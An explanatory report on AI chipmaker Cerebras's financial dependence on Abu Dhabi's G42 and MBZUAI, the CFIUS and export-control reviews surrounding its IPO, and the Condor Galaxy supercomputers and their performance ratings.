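# Cerebras, G42 and the US national-security review of Gulf AI compute

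## What are Cerebras and G42, and which US agencies had a say?

Cerebras Systems is a California company that makes computers for artificial intelligence (AI). In 2023 and 2024 it earned most of its revenue from one customer, G42, an AI and cloud-computing company in Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates (UAE). In 2024 G42 also agreed to buy $335 million of Cerebras's shares. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a government body that screens foreign investors, reviewed that purchase while Cerebras was trying to sell shares to the public for the first time. The offering stalled, and Cerebras withdrew it in October 2025. The company did not go public until May 2026. A second agency, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), separately decides which AI hardware American companies may ship to the Gulf.

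### Cerebras

Cerebras' five founders trace the idea for the company to 2015 in a letter to investors in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). They incorporated the business in April 2016, according to the draft prospectus that Cerebras (2024) sent to the US securities regulator. Andrew Feldman, the chief executive, had already built and sold a hardware company, SeaMicro, with the other four founders.

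Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia is by far the largest seller of them. A large AI model does not fit on one GPU, so engineers spread the work over hundreds or thousands of them, and moving data between the chips takes time and electricity. Chipmakers normally print many copies of a chip on a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, and then cut the copies apart. Cerebras leaves the wafer in one piece and makes it into a single processor, which it says is 58 times the size of Nvidia's B200 chip, so more of the data stays on one piece of silicon. Cerebras says this lets a finished model answer questions at up to 15 times the speed of leading GPU systems.

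The processor sits inside a computer with its own power supply and cooling. The second generation of that computer is the CS-2 and the third is the CS-3. Cerebras can link up to 2,048 CS-3s into one supercomputer. Some customers buy the machines and install them on their own premises, while others rent time on machines in a data center and use them remotely. The choice has legal consequences because a rented machine can serve a customer abroad without crossing a border.

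Before the large G42 orders, Cerebras was a small company with heavy costs. In 2022 it had $24.6 million in revenue and lost $177.7 million. Cerebras disclosed in the draft that it had lost a total of $728.2 million by the middle of 2024. It needed outside capital, and one very large buyer could change its finances within a year.

### G42

G42 (Group 42 Holding Ltd) was founded in 2018. Its chairman and controlling shareholder is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family and the UAE's national security adviser. Mubadala, an investment company owned by the Abu Dhabi state, took a stake in 2020. Although G42 is formally a private company, US reviewers had to consider its chairman's senior security post in a foreign government. Its American shareholders include the private equity firm Silver Lake, which invested $800 million in 2021, and Microsoft, which announced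 a $1.5 billion investment in April 2024 that put Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, on G42's board.

The UAE wants to become a center of AI development, and much of that plan depends on G42. G42's subsidiary Khazna operates data centers, and another, Core42, runs its cloud and computing business. A third, Inception, worked with Cerebras and Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) on Jais, an Arabic-English language model launched in August 2023. In May 2025 G42 announced Stargate UAE, a very large computing site in Abu Dhabi, together with OpenAI, Nvidia, Oracle, SoftBank and Cisco. All of this depends on American chips and therefore on the goodwill of the US government, some of whose officials distrusted G42 because of its past dealings with Chinese companies.

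By the summer of 2024 G42 was Cerebras's customer, cloud partner and investor. It supplied more than four-fifths of Cerebras's revenue. It also owned the Condor Galaxy Cloud, a service running on supercomputers that Cerebras had built for it, and Cerebras sold computing time to other customers through that service. G42 had held a small stake in Cerebras since 2021 and now had an option on more shares, which Cerebras listed in the draft as the "G42 Option."

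The relationship was unusually hard to end because, if G42 stopped ordering, Cerebras would lose its main source of income, part of its route to other customers and an expected investment all at once. Cerebras warned investors that it would be harmed by any adverse change in G42's demand, G42's ability to perform its contracts or the laws that applied to G42.

US law divides the review of such a relationship between agencies. CFIUS examines share purchases, and BIS examines machine shipments. Neither has a general mandate to examine whether an American company relies too heavily on one foreign buyer.

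### CFIUS: who acquires rights in a US business

CFIUS reviews certain foreign investments in American businesses and certain foreign purchases of American real estate to determine their effect on national security, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury, whose secretary chairs the committee. The other eight members include the secretaries of State, Defense, Commerce, Homeland Security and Energy and the attorney general. The committee can review takeovers that would give a foreigner control. Since 2018, it has also been able to review some minority stakes in companies with sensitive technology, the category that mattered for Cerebras.

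Buyer and seller usually start the process themselves. Filing is voluntary in most cases, but companies have a reason to file. Once CFIUS clears a deal it is largely barred from reopening it, whereas it can come back to an unreported deal at any time, even years after the money has changed hands. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, sets out the timetable for a full filing:

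- a review of 45 days;
- an investigation of another 45 days if concerns remain, or if a foreign government controls the buyer;
- an extension of 15 days in extraordinary circumstances;
- 15 days for the president to decide, if the committee refers the deal to the White House.

The rules limit the whole process to 120 days, but it can take much longer because companies that run out of time withdraw their filing and submit it again, which restarts the 120 days.

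Only the president can prohibit a deal. To do so, he must find credible evidence that the foreign buyer might act against national security, and must also find that no other law deals with the danger adequately. The second test ties CFIUS to export controls, because if BIS can contain a risk by refusing a license, that risk is, in principle, a weaker ground for blocking an investment.

Presidents have issued only eleven outright prohibitions since 1990, four of them over semiconductor companies and none against an Emirati buyer. CFIUS more often influences deals by delaying them or imposing conditions. In 2025 it received 207 full filings and investigated 114, according to the Congressional Research Service. Companies withdrew 58 filings during the investigation, mostly to file again. CFIUS imposed conditions in 25 cases, and parties abandoned seven deals because they could not resolve its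 concerns or would not accept its terms. Such a process is harder on a company about to sell shares to the public than on one with enough cash to wait.

Emirati investors had dealt with CFIUS before. In 2007, Congress gave the committee a firmer basis in statute after a dispute over a UAE company's plan to buy commercial operations at six American ports.

### BIS: what goes where, and to whom

BIS regulates exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. It also chairs the process in which other departments, including Defense and State, give their views (Congressional Research Service, 2020). Its present authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress passed as part of the same public law that extended CFIUS's reach to minority stakes.

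An export license is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send a controlled item to a particular country or recipient. Most commercial goods do not need one. According to BIS, whether an item needs a license depends on its technical characteristics, destination, end use and end user. The same computer might need no license for one country, require one for a second and have no realistic chance of approval for a third. BIS sorts countries into lists called Country Groups to help decide which treatment applies.

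In October 2023, BIS extended its license requirement for advanced chips to more countries, including the UAE, so Cerebras needed a license to send its systems to Abu Dhabi. It obtained one to export CS-2s to G42. However, the machines G42 had bought by August 2024 were all in the United States or due to go there, and Cerebras took the position that these needed no license.

BIS can refuse an application, leave it pending, or grant it with conditions that the seller or buyer finds too burdensome. Companies that break the rules risk fines, criminal penalties and the loss of their right to export. BIS does not approve shareholders. CFIUS could have reviewed G42's share purchase even if G42 had never placed an order, and Cerebras would have needed a license to ship machines to Abu Dhabi whether or not G42 wanted shares.

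The export rules also change faster than the investment rules, and they can be loosened or tightened. In July 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed its controls on the UAE, and G42 and Core42 no longer needed licenses for AI chips and servers (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026). Four months later the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened its controls on remote access to chips. Exporters need a license to supply foreign data centers that rent out significant amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026).

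### The public offering and the S-1

In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells its shares to the public for the first time and lists them on a stock exchange. The company raises money, and its founders, employees and early investors can eventually sell their shares on the exchange. In return, the company must publicly disclose its finances.

It does so in a registration statement, the S-1, which it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. The investment firm MicroVentures describes the S-1 as a required public account of a company's business, finances and risks. Filing it starts an SEC review that must finish before shares go on sale. Companies can first submit drafts confidentially. Cerebras was on its third draft by 29 August 2024 and filed publicly the following month.

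A private company can keep its customers secret, but one preparing an IPO has strong reasons to be frank, because investors who lose money can sue over a misleading prospectus. Cerebras listed its dependence on G42 fourth in its summary of the main risks, and its need for export licenses fifth. The draft prospectus also disclosed G42's exact share of revenue, the CS-2 license and the location of the machines. Anyone in Washington with doubts about G42 could soon read much of the same information in a public document.

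An S-1 can also reveal pending approvals. CFIUS does not confirm which deals it is reviewing, so the filing is one of the few places where outsiders can learn of a review. The approval also affected what investors would be buying. Cerebras left the shares that G42 might acquire under its option out of the planned share count and described their number as variable. Until the purchase was settled, a buyer in the IPO could not know how many shares there would be or how much of the company G42 would own.

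Cerebras first filed to go public in September 2024 and withdrew the offering in October 2025 without having set a price or other terms, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems files for an estimated $2 billion IPO* (2026).

### Timeline

- 2021: G42 buys its first stake in Cerebras.
- July 2023: G42 agrees to pay about $100 million for the first Condor Galaxy supercomputer.
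- October 2023: BIS extends its license requirement for advanced chips to more countries, including the UAE.
- September 2024: Cerebras files its first public S-1, with G42's $335 million share purchase still unresolved.
- March 2025: Cerebras announces that it has CFIUS clearance for the sale of shares to G42.
- October 2025: Cerebras withdraws the offering.
- April 2026: Cerebras files a new S-1.
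- May 2026: Cerebras lists on the Nasdaq exchange. The offering raises $6.4 billion, according to the results statement that Cerebras (2026) issued in June.
- July 2026: The UAE becomes the first Arab country in Country Group A:5, a list of trusted export destinations, as reported by Ata, in *Major US boost for UAE*.
- November 2026: Cerebras's shares rise 17% on its third-quarter results and a deal with Microsoft, as Wheatley (2026), in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, reported on the 12th. The BIS rule on remote access takes effect on the 19th.

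## How much of Cerebras's revenue came from G42?

G42 supplied 83% of Cerebras's revenue in 2023 and 85% in 2024. Its share fell to 24% in 2025, but another Abu Dhabi customer, the university MBZUAI, supplied 62% that year. Together they accounted for about the same share of revenue as G42 alone had in 2024, and their combined spending rose from about $247 million in 2024 to about $439 million in 2025. The customer mix began to shift in 2026, when Cerebras started work on a very large contract with OpenAI.

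Cerebras reports each large customer's share as a whole percentage, so most of the dollar amounts in brackets are approximate. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Period | Total revenue | G42 | MBZUAI | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $24.6M | – | – | – |
| 2023 | $78.7M | 83% ($65M) | – | – |
| First half of 2024 | $136.4M | 87% ($119M) | – | – |
| 2024, full year | $290.3M | 85% ($247M) | – | – |
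| First quarter of 2025 | $99.5M | 64% ($64M) | 24% ($24M) | 88% ($88M) |
| 2025, full year | $510.0M | 24% ($122M) | 62% ($316M) | 86% ($439M) |
| First quarter of 2026 | $193.4M | 11% ($21M) | 63% ($122M) | 74% ($143M) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $180.1M | – | – | – |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $210.8M | – | – | – |

The two first-quarter rows come from Cerebras's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report that listed American companies file. The totals for the later quarters come from The Energy Mag's *Cerebras Systems Details Q2 2026 Results* (2026) and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026).

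### From G42 to the university

G42's own spending roughly halved between 2024 and 2025, and most of the drop came after March 2025. G42 was still much the larger of the two Abu Dhabi customers in the first quarter of 2025. Subtracting that quarter from the full year leaves about $59 million from G42 (14% of revenue) and about $292 million from the university, MBZUAI (71%), over the remaining nine months.

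The combined figure for 2025 is well supported. Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO* also puts G42 and MBZUAI together at about 86% of revenue. The split between them comes from 7wData, a weaker source, but it can be checked against Cerebras's revenue by region, which is based on where customers are billed. In 2025 Cerebras billed $322.2 million to customers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, according to Stock Analysis' *Cerebras Systems Inc. (CBRS)* (2026), which is very close to the $316 million that a 62% share implies for MBZUAI. The figures are just as close in the first quarters of 2025 ($24.6 million for the region and $24 million for MBZUAI) and 2026 ($123.2 million and $122 million). MBZUAI seems to account for nearly everything that Cerebras bills to the region.

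The same accounts show that Cerebras billed only $7.6 million to the whole region in 2024, less than 3% of its revenue. If it billed MBZUAI there that year as well, any purchases by the university cannot have exceeded that amount. Cerebras must have billed most of G42's far larger orders to an American address, since it recorded $282.7 million of its 2024 revenue in the United States. Billing locations do not establish where a machine is or who uses it.

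Cerebras's largest customer supplied 85% of its revenue in 2024 and 62% in 2025. That drop is less reassuring to investors because Cerebras classes G42 and MBZUAI, both in Abu Dhabi, as related parties with respect to each other. US accounting rules use that term for organizations under common control and for cases where one party can significantly influence another's decisions. The label does not make the university a G42 subsidiary, but it does mean Cerebras cannot treat the two as unconnected buyers whose orders would rise and fall separately. Together they supplied 86% of revenue in 2025.

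Sales to other customers grew from about $13 million in 2023 to $71 million in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 they reached about $50 million, up from $12 million a year earlier, and OpenAI accounted for a third of that $50 million.

### What G42 agreed to buy

G42's share of Cerebras's revenue peaked in the first half of 2024. According to Sacra's *Cerebras Revenue Concentrated in G42*, G42 paid $119.1 million in those six months and supplied 97% of hardware revenue. Most of this money was for the Condor Galaxy supercomputers.

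In May 2024, G42 committed to buy $1.43 billion of products and services from Cerebras, 18 times the company's 2023 revenue. Cerebras's annual revenue had never exceeded $100 million, and the commitment was large enough to plan production around. Sacra argues that by paying for a series of large installations, G42 turned what would have been a hard sale to corporate customers into a capacity partnership lasting several years.

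A purchase commitment becomes revenue only as the seller delivers. From July 2024 to March 2026, Cerebras recognized about $271 million in revenue from G42, less than a fifth of the $1.43 billion commitment. Even if all of MBZUAI's purchases in that period had counted toward the commitment, the total would have been about $709 million, or half.

G42 paid for some of its orders in advance. Cerebras records such a payment as a deposit, a form of debt to the customer, until it delivers the order. The deposit then becomes revenue but brings in no new cash, so Cerebras can report strong sales in a quarter when its cash flow is weak. In the first quarter of 2025, its operations used $54.9 million in cash, more than twice its net loss of $23.9 million, mainly because customer deposits fell by $159.6 million. Deposits stood at $354.5 million at the end of 2025, half as much as Cerebras held in cash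 and cash equivalents. Cerebras does not break down its deposits by customer, but it names prepayments as one of the main ways it has financed itself.

G42 also received volume discounts, which reduce Cerebras's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of making and delivering its products). In the first quarter of 2025, when G42 supplied 64% of revenue, the gross margin was about 31% on hardware and 68% on cloud and other services, or 41.8% overall. A year later the hardware margin had risen to 41%, which Cerebras attributes to cheaper materials and more efficient manufacturing. Because margins depend on both prices and costs, these figures do not isolate the effect of G42's discounts.

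As a further concession, Cerebras issued G42 two warrants in December 2025 and April 2026, giving it the right to buy shares at a fixed price of one cent each. Cerebras valued the warrants at about $302 million in total. Because G42 is a customer, Cerebras must treat that value as a price reduction and subtract it from revenue gradually, possibly until October 2031. The warrants were separate from the $335 million share purchase that CFIUS reviewed.

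### Unpaid invoices

A few customers also owe most of Cerebras's unpaid invoices. At the end of 2025, MBZUAI owed 78% of the total, about $39 million out of $50.4 million. By 31 March 2026, its share had fallen to 41% of $62.6 million. G42 owed another 13% and a customer Cerebras does not name owed 32%, bringing the three customers' combined share to 86%.

At the end of 2025, MBZUAI owed Cerebras the equivalent of about six or seven weeks of its average purchases that year. Cerebras held seven times as much in customer deposits as it had in unpaid invoices, so it could have absorbed a default by the university, though the default would have hurt. If the university had stopped ordering, Cerebras would have lost far more: $316 million a year in sales.

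### What one large buyer offers a young hardware company

Cerebras might not have survived without its Abu Dhabi customers, G42 and MBZUAI, although relying on so few customers is often a sign of weakness. Designing a processor costs roughly the same whether the company sells ten machines or a thousand. In the first quarter of 2025, Cerebras spent $52.8 million on research and development but earned only about $12 million in revenue from customers outside Abu Dhabi. Without G42 and MBZUAI, it would have needed to raise much more from investors or cut its engineering work.

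Making more of the same product also teaches a manufacturer to waste less material and produce fewer faults that need repair, and the rise in Cerebras's hardware margin fits that pattern. Large orders also let Cerebras run its machines at a scale that few early customers could have paid for.

A large working installation can also persuade other buyers, but it is hard to measure how much G42 helped Cerebras in this way. In the founders' letter in its final prospectus, Cerebras (2026) says its first two generations of machines, delivered in 2020 and 2022, struggled to find a market. The founders attribute the later improvement to ChatGPT and growing demand for fast answers from AI models. They name OpenAI and Amazon as customers but do not mention G42. The omission is understandable in a document for investors who already worried about the G42 connection, but it leaves open whether OpenAI and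 Amazon would have trusted a supplier with no record of building supercomputers.

The danger of having so few buyers showed in 2025. Without MBZUAI's purchases, and with all else equal, Cerebras's revenue that year would have been about $194 million, a third less than in 2024, and the company would have been trying to go public with shrinking sales. The university's purchases prevented this, but Cerebras had limited control over whether a second Abu Dhabi buyer would appear when the first cut back.

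Having MBZUAI, a university, as a second large customer did not reduce Cerebras's political exposure, because it is in the same city as G42. The risk factors in the quarterly report cover changes in the laws that apply to G42, MBZUAI or the UAE as a whole. A US decision to restrict AI exports to the UAE could affect both customers at once, even if their budgets are separate. Cerebras would be much better protected if its two large customers were in different countries.

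### How OpenAI and Amazon change the mix

In December 2025, Cerebras signed an agreement with OpenAI that is far larger than any it had made with G42. OpenAI must buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity, measured by the electricity the machines can draw. Cerebras expects to deliver it in stages from 2026 to 2028 and values the deal at more than $20 billion. OpenAI may buy a further 1,250 megawatts by the end of 2030. The capacity is for inference, which means running finished AI models to answer users' requests.

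Very little of this had become revenue by the spring of 2026. Cerebras recognized $16.9 million from OpenAI in the first quarter, about 9% of its total revenue, while the two Abu Dhabi customers still supplied 74%. On 31 March 2026 Cerebras had $25.0 billion of work under contract that it had not yet performed, equal to 49 years of sales at the 2025 rate. It expects to recognize about $4 billion of this by March 2028, about $11 billion in the two years after that, and the rest later. Part of the $25.0 billion is reimbursement from OpenAI for some rent, electricity and other data-center costs, rather than income from Cerebras's own technology.

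The money from OpenAI also depends on Cerebras meeting a demanding schedule for supplying capacity across a set number of data centers. If it delivers late, or if its service falls too far below the agreed standard, OpenAI can cancel some or all of the contract. To meet demand, Cerebras signed data-center leases in the first half of 2026 that will cost at least $3.9 billion over their terms. It warns that such leases are generally long and hard to end. If a cloud customer leaves, Cerebras may still have to pay for buildings it no longer needs. G42 and MBZUAI mostly bought machines, which left Cerebras with fewer long-term costs if orders stopped.

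Revenue from Amazon is less certain. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), signed an agreement with Cerebras in June 2026 that begins with a lease of Cerebras systems for several years in AWS data centers and gives AWS options to obtain more. Cerebras guarantees a minimum manufacturing capacity, but AWS does not have to buy anything beyond the initial lease. If AWS declines, Cerebras may have surplus stock and idle production. Microsoft's deal helped lift Cerebras's share price in November. It may begin to contribute revenue in the first quarter of 2027, Feldman told CNBC, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026).

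By the third quarter of 2026, Cerebras's sales were shifting away from hardware, the kind of business G42 had brought. 24/7 Wall St. reported that revenue from cloud and other services rose to $141.9 million, while hardware revenue fell to $68.9 million from $96.8 million a year earlier. Hardware's share of revenue had dropped from 73% in 2024 to a third. The Abu Dhabi customers' combined share had probably fallen too. To hold it at 74%, they would have had to buy all the hardware Cerebras sold that quarter and account for about three-fifths of its cloud and services revenue.

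The change has been expensive. Cerebras is renting computing capacity until more of its own is ready, which it expected to lower its cloud margin by 10 to 15 percentage points for the rest of 2026, according to Quartz (2026). Yicai's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026) reported an overall gross margin of 20% in the third quarter, against analysts' forecasts of 35.7%. Customer warrants reduced reported revenue by $36.4 million. The company therefore also publishes "core" revenue, which adds back the warrant reductions and excludes the data-center costs it passes on to customers. It expected core revenue of $940 million to $960 million for 2026, up from the $880 million to $890 million that Cerebras (2026) had forecast with its second-quarter results.

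OpenAI has taken on several of the roles that G42 once combined. It is the dominant source of Cerebras's future orders, and in January 2026 it lent the company about $1.0 billion at 6% interest, which Cerebras can repay in computing services instead of cash. OpenAI also holds a warrant to buy up to 33.4 million Cerebras shares, about 15% of those outstanding in June 2026, at almost no cost. Most of that warrant vests only as the business relationship reaches agreed milestones. AWS has a smaller warrant, for 2.7 million shares at $100 each, most of which vests as Amazon's payments to Cerebras grow.

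The OpenAI contract also makes it harder for Cerebras to find other customers, because it bars the company from supplying certain products and services to some of OpenAI's named competitors. The AWS agreement has exclusivity terms too. Cerebras acknowledges that such terms may keep it from working with leading AI companies, the customers most able to place orders this large.

Cerebras is therefore replacing its dependence on G42 with dependence on OpenAI, at least among the contracts signed by March 2026. It states only that OpenAI accounts for "a significant amount" of the $25.0 billion. If nearly all of the deal's value was still in that total, OpenAI's share was around four-fifths, close to G42's share of revenue in 2024. Relying on OpenAI carries less foreign-policy risk, since a ban on exports to the UAE would not stop Cerebras from serving an American company at home. The commercial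 risk may be greater, because the sums are much larger and Cerebras must spend heavily before most of the revenue arrives. By December 2026, investors were watching OpenAI's finances closely. That month, Prior (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras* that this one customer relationship was moving Cerebras's shares more than any major technology partnership.

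## What are the Condor Galaxy supercomputers?

Condor Galaxy is a group of AI supercomputers that Cerebras built in the United States for G42. The two companies planned nine machines with a combined rating of 36 exaFLOPS (one exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second) and have described three of them in detail. By October 2024 G42 counted 21 exaFLOPS of computing power in the United States, most of it in Condor Galaxy. Cerebras's ratings include calculations that its processors skip, and without those each of the first two machines has about an eighth of its advertised power.

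| Machine | Announced | Site | Systems | Advertised exaFLOPS | ExaFLOPS without skipped calculations | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condor Galaxy 1 | July 2023 | Santa Clara, California | 64 CS-2s | 4 | 0.48 | $100M for the first 32 systems |
| Condor Galaxy 2 | November 2023 | California | 64 CS-2s | 4 | 0.48 | – |
| Condor Galaxy 3 | March 2024 | Dallas, Texas | 64 CS-3s | 8 | about 1 (estimate) | – |

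### The three machines

Cerebras (2023) and G42 announced Condor Galaxy 1 on 20 July 2023 as a machine of 64 CS-2s, but only half of it was running. The Next Platform, a trade publication, reported that Cerebras had installed 32 CS-2s in ten days and would double that within about 12 weeks. G42 was paying $100 million for the first 32, which covered building and managing the cluster.

According to Industry Today's *Cerebras and G42 Complete 4 exaFLOP AI Supercomputer*, G42 announced on November 15, 2023 that the first machine was complete and that work had begun on an identical second one, Condor Galaxy 2. The Next Platform had expected Condor Galaxy 2 to go to Austin, Texas, but G42 put it in California. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), a research paper on training methods, describes it as a working cluster of 64 CS-2s, its full size.

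Condor Galaxy 3 also moved, from a planned site in Asheville, North Carolina, to Dallas. It uses the newer CS-3, which Cerebras rates at twice the speed of the CS-2. In the March 2024 announcement, Cerebras (2024) counted the machine in the network's "current total" of 16 exaFLOPS, although it was not due to open until the second quarter. Cerebras's *AI Supercomputers* page still lists it in Dallas, with 64 CS-3s.

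All three machines divide their work the same way. A separate memory unit holds the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The network sends every CS-2 or CS-3 a copy of the weights, one layer at a time, and each computer applies them to a different portion of the training data. The computers send back proposed corrections, the network adds these together, and the memory unit updates the weights. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023), the technical paper on the first Jais model, describes this cycle for Condor Galaxy 1. Because every computer receives a full copy of each layer, engineers do not have to split the model, as they often must with GPUs.

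The reported costs are inconsistent. The Next Platform estimated $900 million for all nine planned machines, and Shilov (2023), in *Cerebras to Enable 'Condor Galaxy' Network of AI Supercomputers*, gave a total of over $900 million. Both figures imply $100 million for each 64-system machine. But if $100 million bought only 32 systems, the planned 576 would cost $1.8 billion at the same rate. The higher unit price is more plausible because heise online's *For super AI supercomputers* puts a single CS-2 at around $2.5 million, so 32 of them would cost about $80 million before any charge for running them.

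Cerebras and G42 gave no price for Condor Galaxy 2 or 3 when they announced them, but Cerebras said the CS-3's processor doubled performance "for the same price" as the previous one. If that was also true of the whole computer, 64 CS-3s would have cost around $160 million at heise online's price, before any volume discount.

### What the exaFLOPS figures count

A FLOPS rating depends on how many bits are used for each number in a calculation. Cerebras quotes its figures for 16-bit numbers, a common format for training AI models. Rankings of scientific supercomputers use 64-bit numbers, which require much more work per calculation and are not supported by Cerebras's processors. The 4 exaFLOPS of Condor Galaxy 1 therefore cannot be compared with the rating of a national laboratory's machine.

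The rating also depends on how the manufacturer treats zeros. Training consists mostly of multiplications, and a suitable processor can skip those that involve a zero. Engineers call data with many zeros "sparse" and data without them "dense". A sparse rating counts the skipped steps as if the processor had performed them. Users get that speed only if their model contains enough zeros, and most models do not unless their developers deliberately remove weights.

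*Beyond Random Sampling* gives the CS-2's peak as 62.5 "AI PetaFLOPs" (a petaFLOPS is a thousandth of an exaFLOPS). Multiplying by 64 systems gives the advertised total:

62.5 petaFLOPS × 64 = 4,000 petaFLOPS = 4 exaFLOPS

Cerebras's own engineers published a much lower peak in *Cerebras-GPT* (2023), a paper on a family of language models that they trained on 16 CS-2s. They put one CS-2 at 7.5 petaFLOPS for 16-bit numbers, as does the chip analyst Gwennap, in *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture*. On that basis the same cluster comes to:

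7.5 petaFLOPS × 64 = 480 petaFLOPS = 0.48 exaFLOPS

The first total is 8.3 times the second. Sparsity accounts for a gap of about that size, since Cerebras says its support for sparse data speeds up training by up to eight times. But Shilov described the 4 exaFLOPS as dense, and The Next Platform said the first 32 systems deliver 2 exaFLOPS even with sparsity switched off. For either to be right, a CS-2 would have to run at more than eight times the peak given in Cerebras's own paper.

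Condor Galaxy 1 can be compared with Nvidia's H100, a leading AI GPU when Cerebras built these machines. The Next Platform rates 500,000 H100s at 1,000 exaFLOPS with sparse data, or 2 petaFLOPS each. Nvidia's sparse figure is twice its dense one, as heise online notes, so one H100 reaches about 1 petaFLOPS on dense data. Condor Galaxy 1's dense peak therefore equals that of roughly 480 H100s. Dividing Cerebras's sparse 4 exaFLOPS by Nvidia's dense figure would give 4,000 H100s, more than eight times too many.

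Peak ratings don't count the time chips spend waiting for data. In the *Cerebras-GPT* tests, 16 CS-2s trained models between 14.5 and 15.9 times as fast as one did, so the cluster lost little speed to coordination. The engineers did not run the same tests on GPUs. A buyer would have to train the same model on both systems to learn how many H100s a Condor Galaxy cluster can replace.

Condor Galaxy 3's dense performance is harder to estimate. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the CS-3's 125 petaFLOPS as a sparse figure and reports that Cerebras has disclosed no dense equivalent. If dense performance doubled along with the advertised figure, each CS-3 would reach 15 petaFLOPS and the whole machine just under 1 exaFLOPS.

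### What was planned and what was built

In 2023, the companies planned to have 576 CS-2s, enough for nine machines like the first, running in 2024. The three machines they later described contain 192 systems, a third of that number, although the faster CS-3s bring their combined rating to 16 of the planned 36 exaFLOPS.

Early accounts differ over where the other six supercomputers would go. G42 called Condor Galaxy a "global network", and Shilov expected the six to be spread around the world. The Next Platform described a final phase that would enlarge the three American sites. In Semafor's *G42’s US compute 4x higher than in the UAE* (2024), G42 executive Talal Al Kaissi said the company had capacity in California, Texas and Minnesota by October 2024. He put the total at 21 exaFLOPS, largely in Condor Galaxy, and expected the network to reach 36 exaFLOPS by the end of that year.

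The total of 21 exaFLOPS is 5 more than the three described machines provide. If Cerebras supplied all of the difference, it would amount to 40 CS-3s. None of the three machines is in Minnesota, so at least some of the extra capacity was probably there. Cerebras's website is consistent with growth of this size. One version of its *Condor Galaxy* page gives the network "over 16 ExaFLOPs" and another gives it "over 20 ExaFLOPs". The best-supported size for the network is therefore 21 exaFLOPS, a little under three-fifths of the original plan.

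Al Kaissi also said that G42 had only 5 exaFLOPS in the UAE, a quarter of its American total. That ratio may be misleading, because Semafor did not report whether the two figures count sparse or dense calculations. If both figures are sparse ratings, and the American capacity was all Cerebras hardware with the CS-2's ratio of sparse to dense performance while the Emirati capacity was all Nvidia hardware, each would come to about 2.5 exaFLOPS on dense data.

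Cerebras and G42 have since announced a joint system for India, which would take the partnership's hardware outside the United States, as early talk of a global network had suggested. But the announcement is weak evidence of a working machine there, because the clusters once planned for Austin and Asheville both went elsewhere, and G42's prediction of 36 exaFLOPS by the end of 2024 was well above the size Cerebras later gave.

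### Who owns, runs and uses the machines

Colovore, a company that rents out data-center space, houses Condor Galaxy 1. G42 paid for the machine, Cerebras operates it, and customers of both companies can use it over a network. Cerebras said in 2023 that it had never before managed a dedicated supercomputer for a partner. Feldman told The Next Platform that he had not expected to build a cloud "for a minute". He said he preferred this to selling machines because Cerebras could choose standard equipment and did not have to fit its computers into each customer's older systems.

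Cerebras sold computing time through two clouds, G42's Condor Galaxy Cloud and its own Cerebras Cloud, according to the *Prospectus Summary* in its 2024 filing. On its website, Cerebras offered to rent customers anything from one system to all 64.

This arrangement gives Cerebras day-to-day control of the hardware. *Beyond Random Sampling* describes a queue that ranks jobs by priority, and software that can change the number of CS-2s working on a job while it runs. The administrator of such a queue can normally see which account submitted a job, how many machines it uses and how long it has been running, and can cancel it. The administrator learns much less about the job's purpose, because a model for summarizing medical records and one for analyzing intercepted messages could use the same number of machines for the same number of days.

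Cerebras presented its role as a safeguard, saying that it operated Condor Galaxy 1 "under U.S. laws" and that this would keep adversary states from using the system. It did not explain in that announcement how it would check a user's identity, whether it would inspect training data, or whether it could turn away a customer whom G42 had accepted. Cerebras and G42 made this commitment only for the first machine, and they named no operator when they announced the second and third.

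G42's power as owner is clearest in its funding decisions. According to Feldman, in July 2023 it had agreed to fund only the first phase, so every later machine depended on a further decision by G42 in Abu Dhabi. The companies also designed the network to serve G42's own cloud customers. Cerebras could therefore run the clusters day to day without controlling whether they grew or whom G42 signed up to use them. Because the clusters were in the United States, American courts and agencies had direct access to the operator and the equipment. Cerebras held that the location also removed the need for an export license.

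### What G42 and others trained on them

The best-documented work on Condor Galaxy is the Arabic-English model Jais. The first version, released in August 2023, has 13 billion parameters. Its developers ran all their experiments on Condor Galaxy 1 and used 16 CS-2s for the final training, a quarter of those in the completed machine. A version with 30 billion parameters was out by November.

Other early models were smaller or more specialized. M42, a healthcare company backed by G42 and Mubadala, worked with Core42 on Med42, a model for clinical questions. Cerebras says Med42 was trained on Condor Galaxy 1 in a weekend and outperformed MedPaLM, Google's medical model. By March 2024 the network had also been used to train Crystal-Coder-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and BTLM-3B-8K, which has 3 billion and is small enough for users with limited hardware. G42 also mentions climate studies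 but doesn't name a model.

The largest project is Jais 2, which comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. MBZUAI, Inception and Cerebras trained it on Condor Galaxy 1 and 2, as they describe in *Jais 2* (2026). The training data contained more than 600 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of Arabic and 1.6 trillion tokens of other web text, mathematics and code. In the developers' tests, Jais 2 scored highest among the open models compared on two collections of Arabic tasks.

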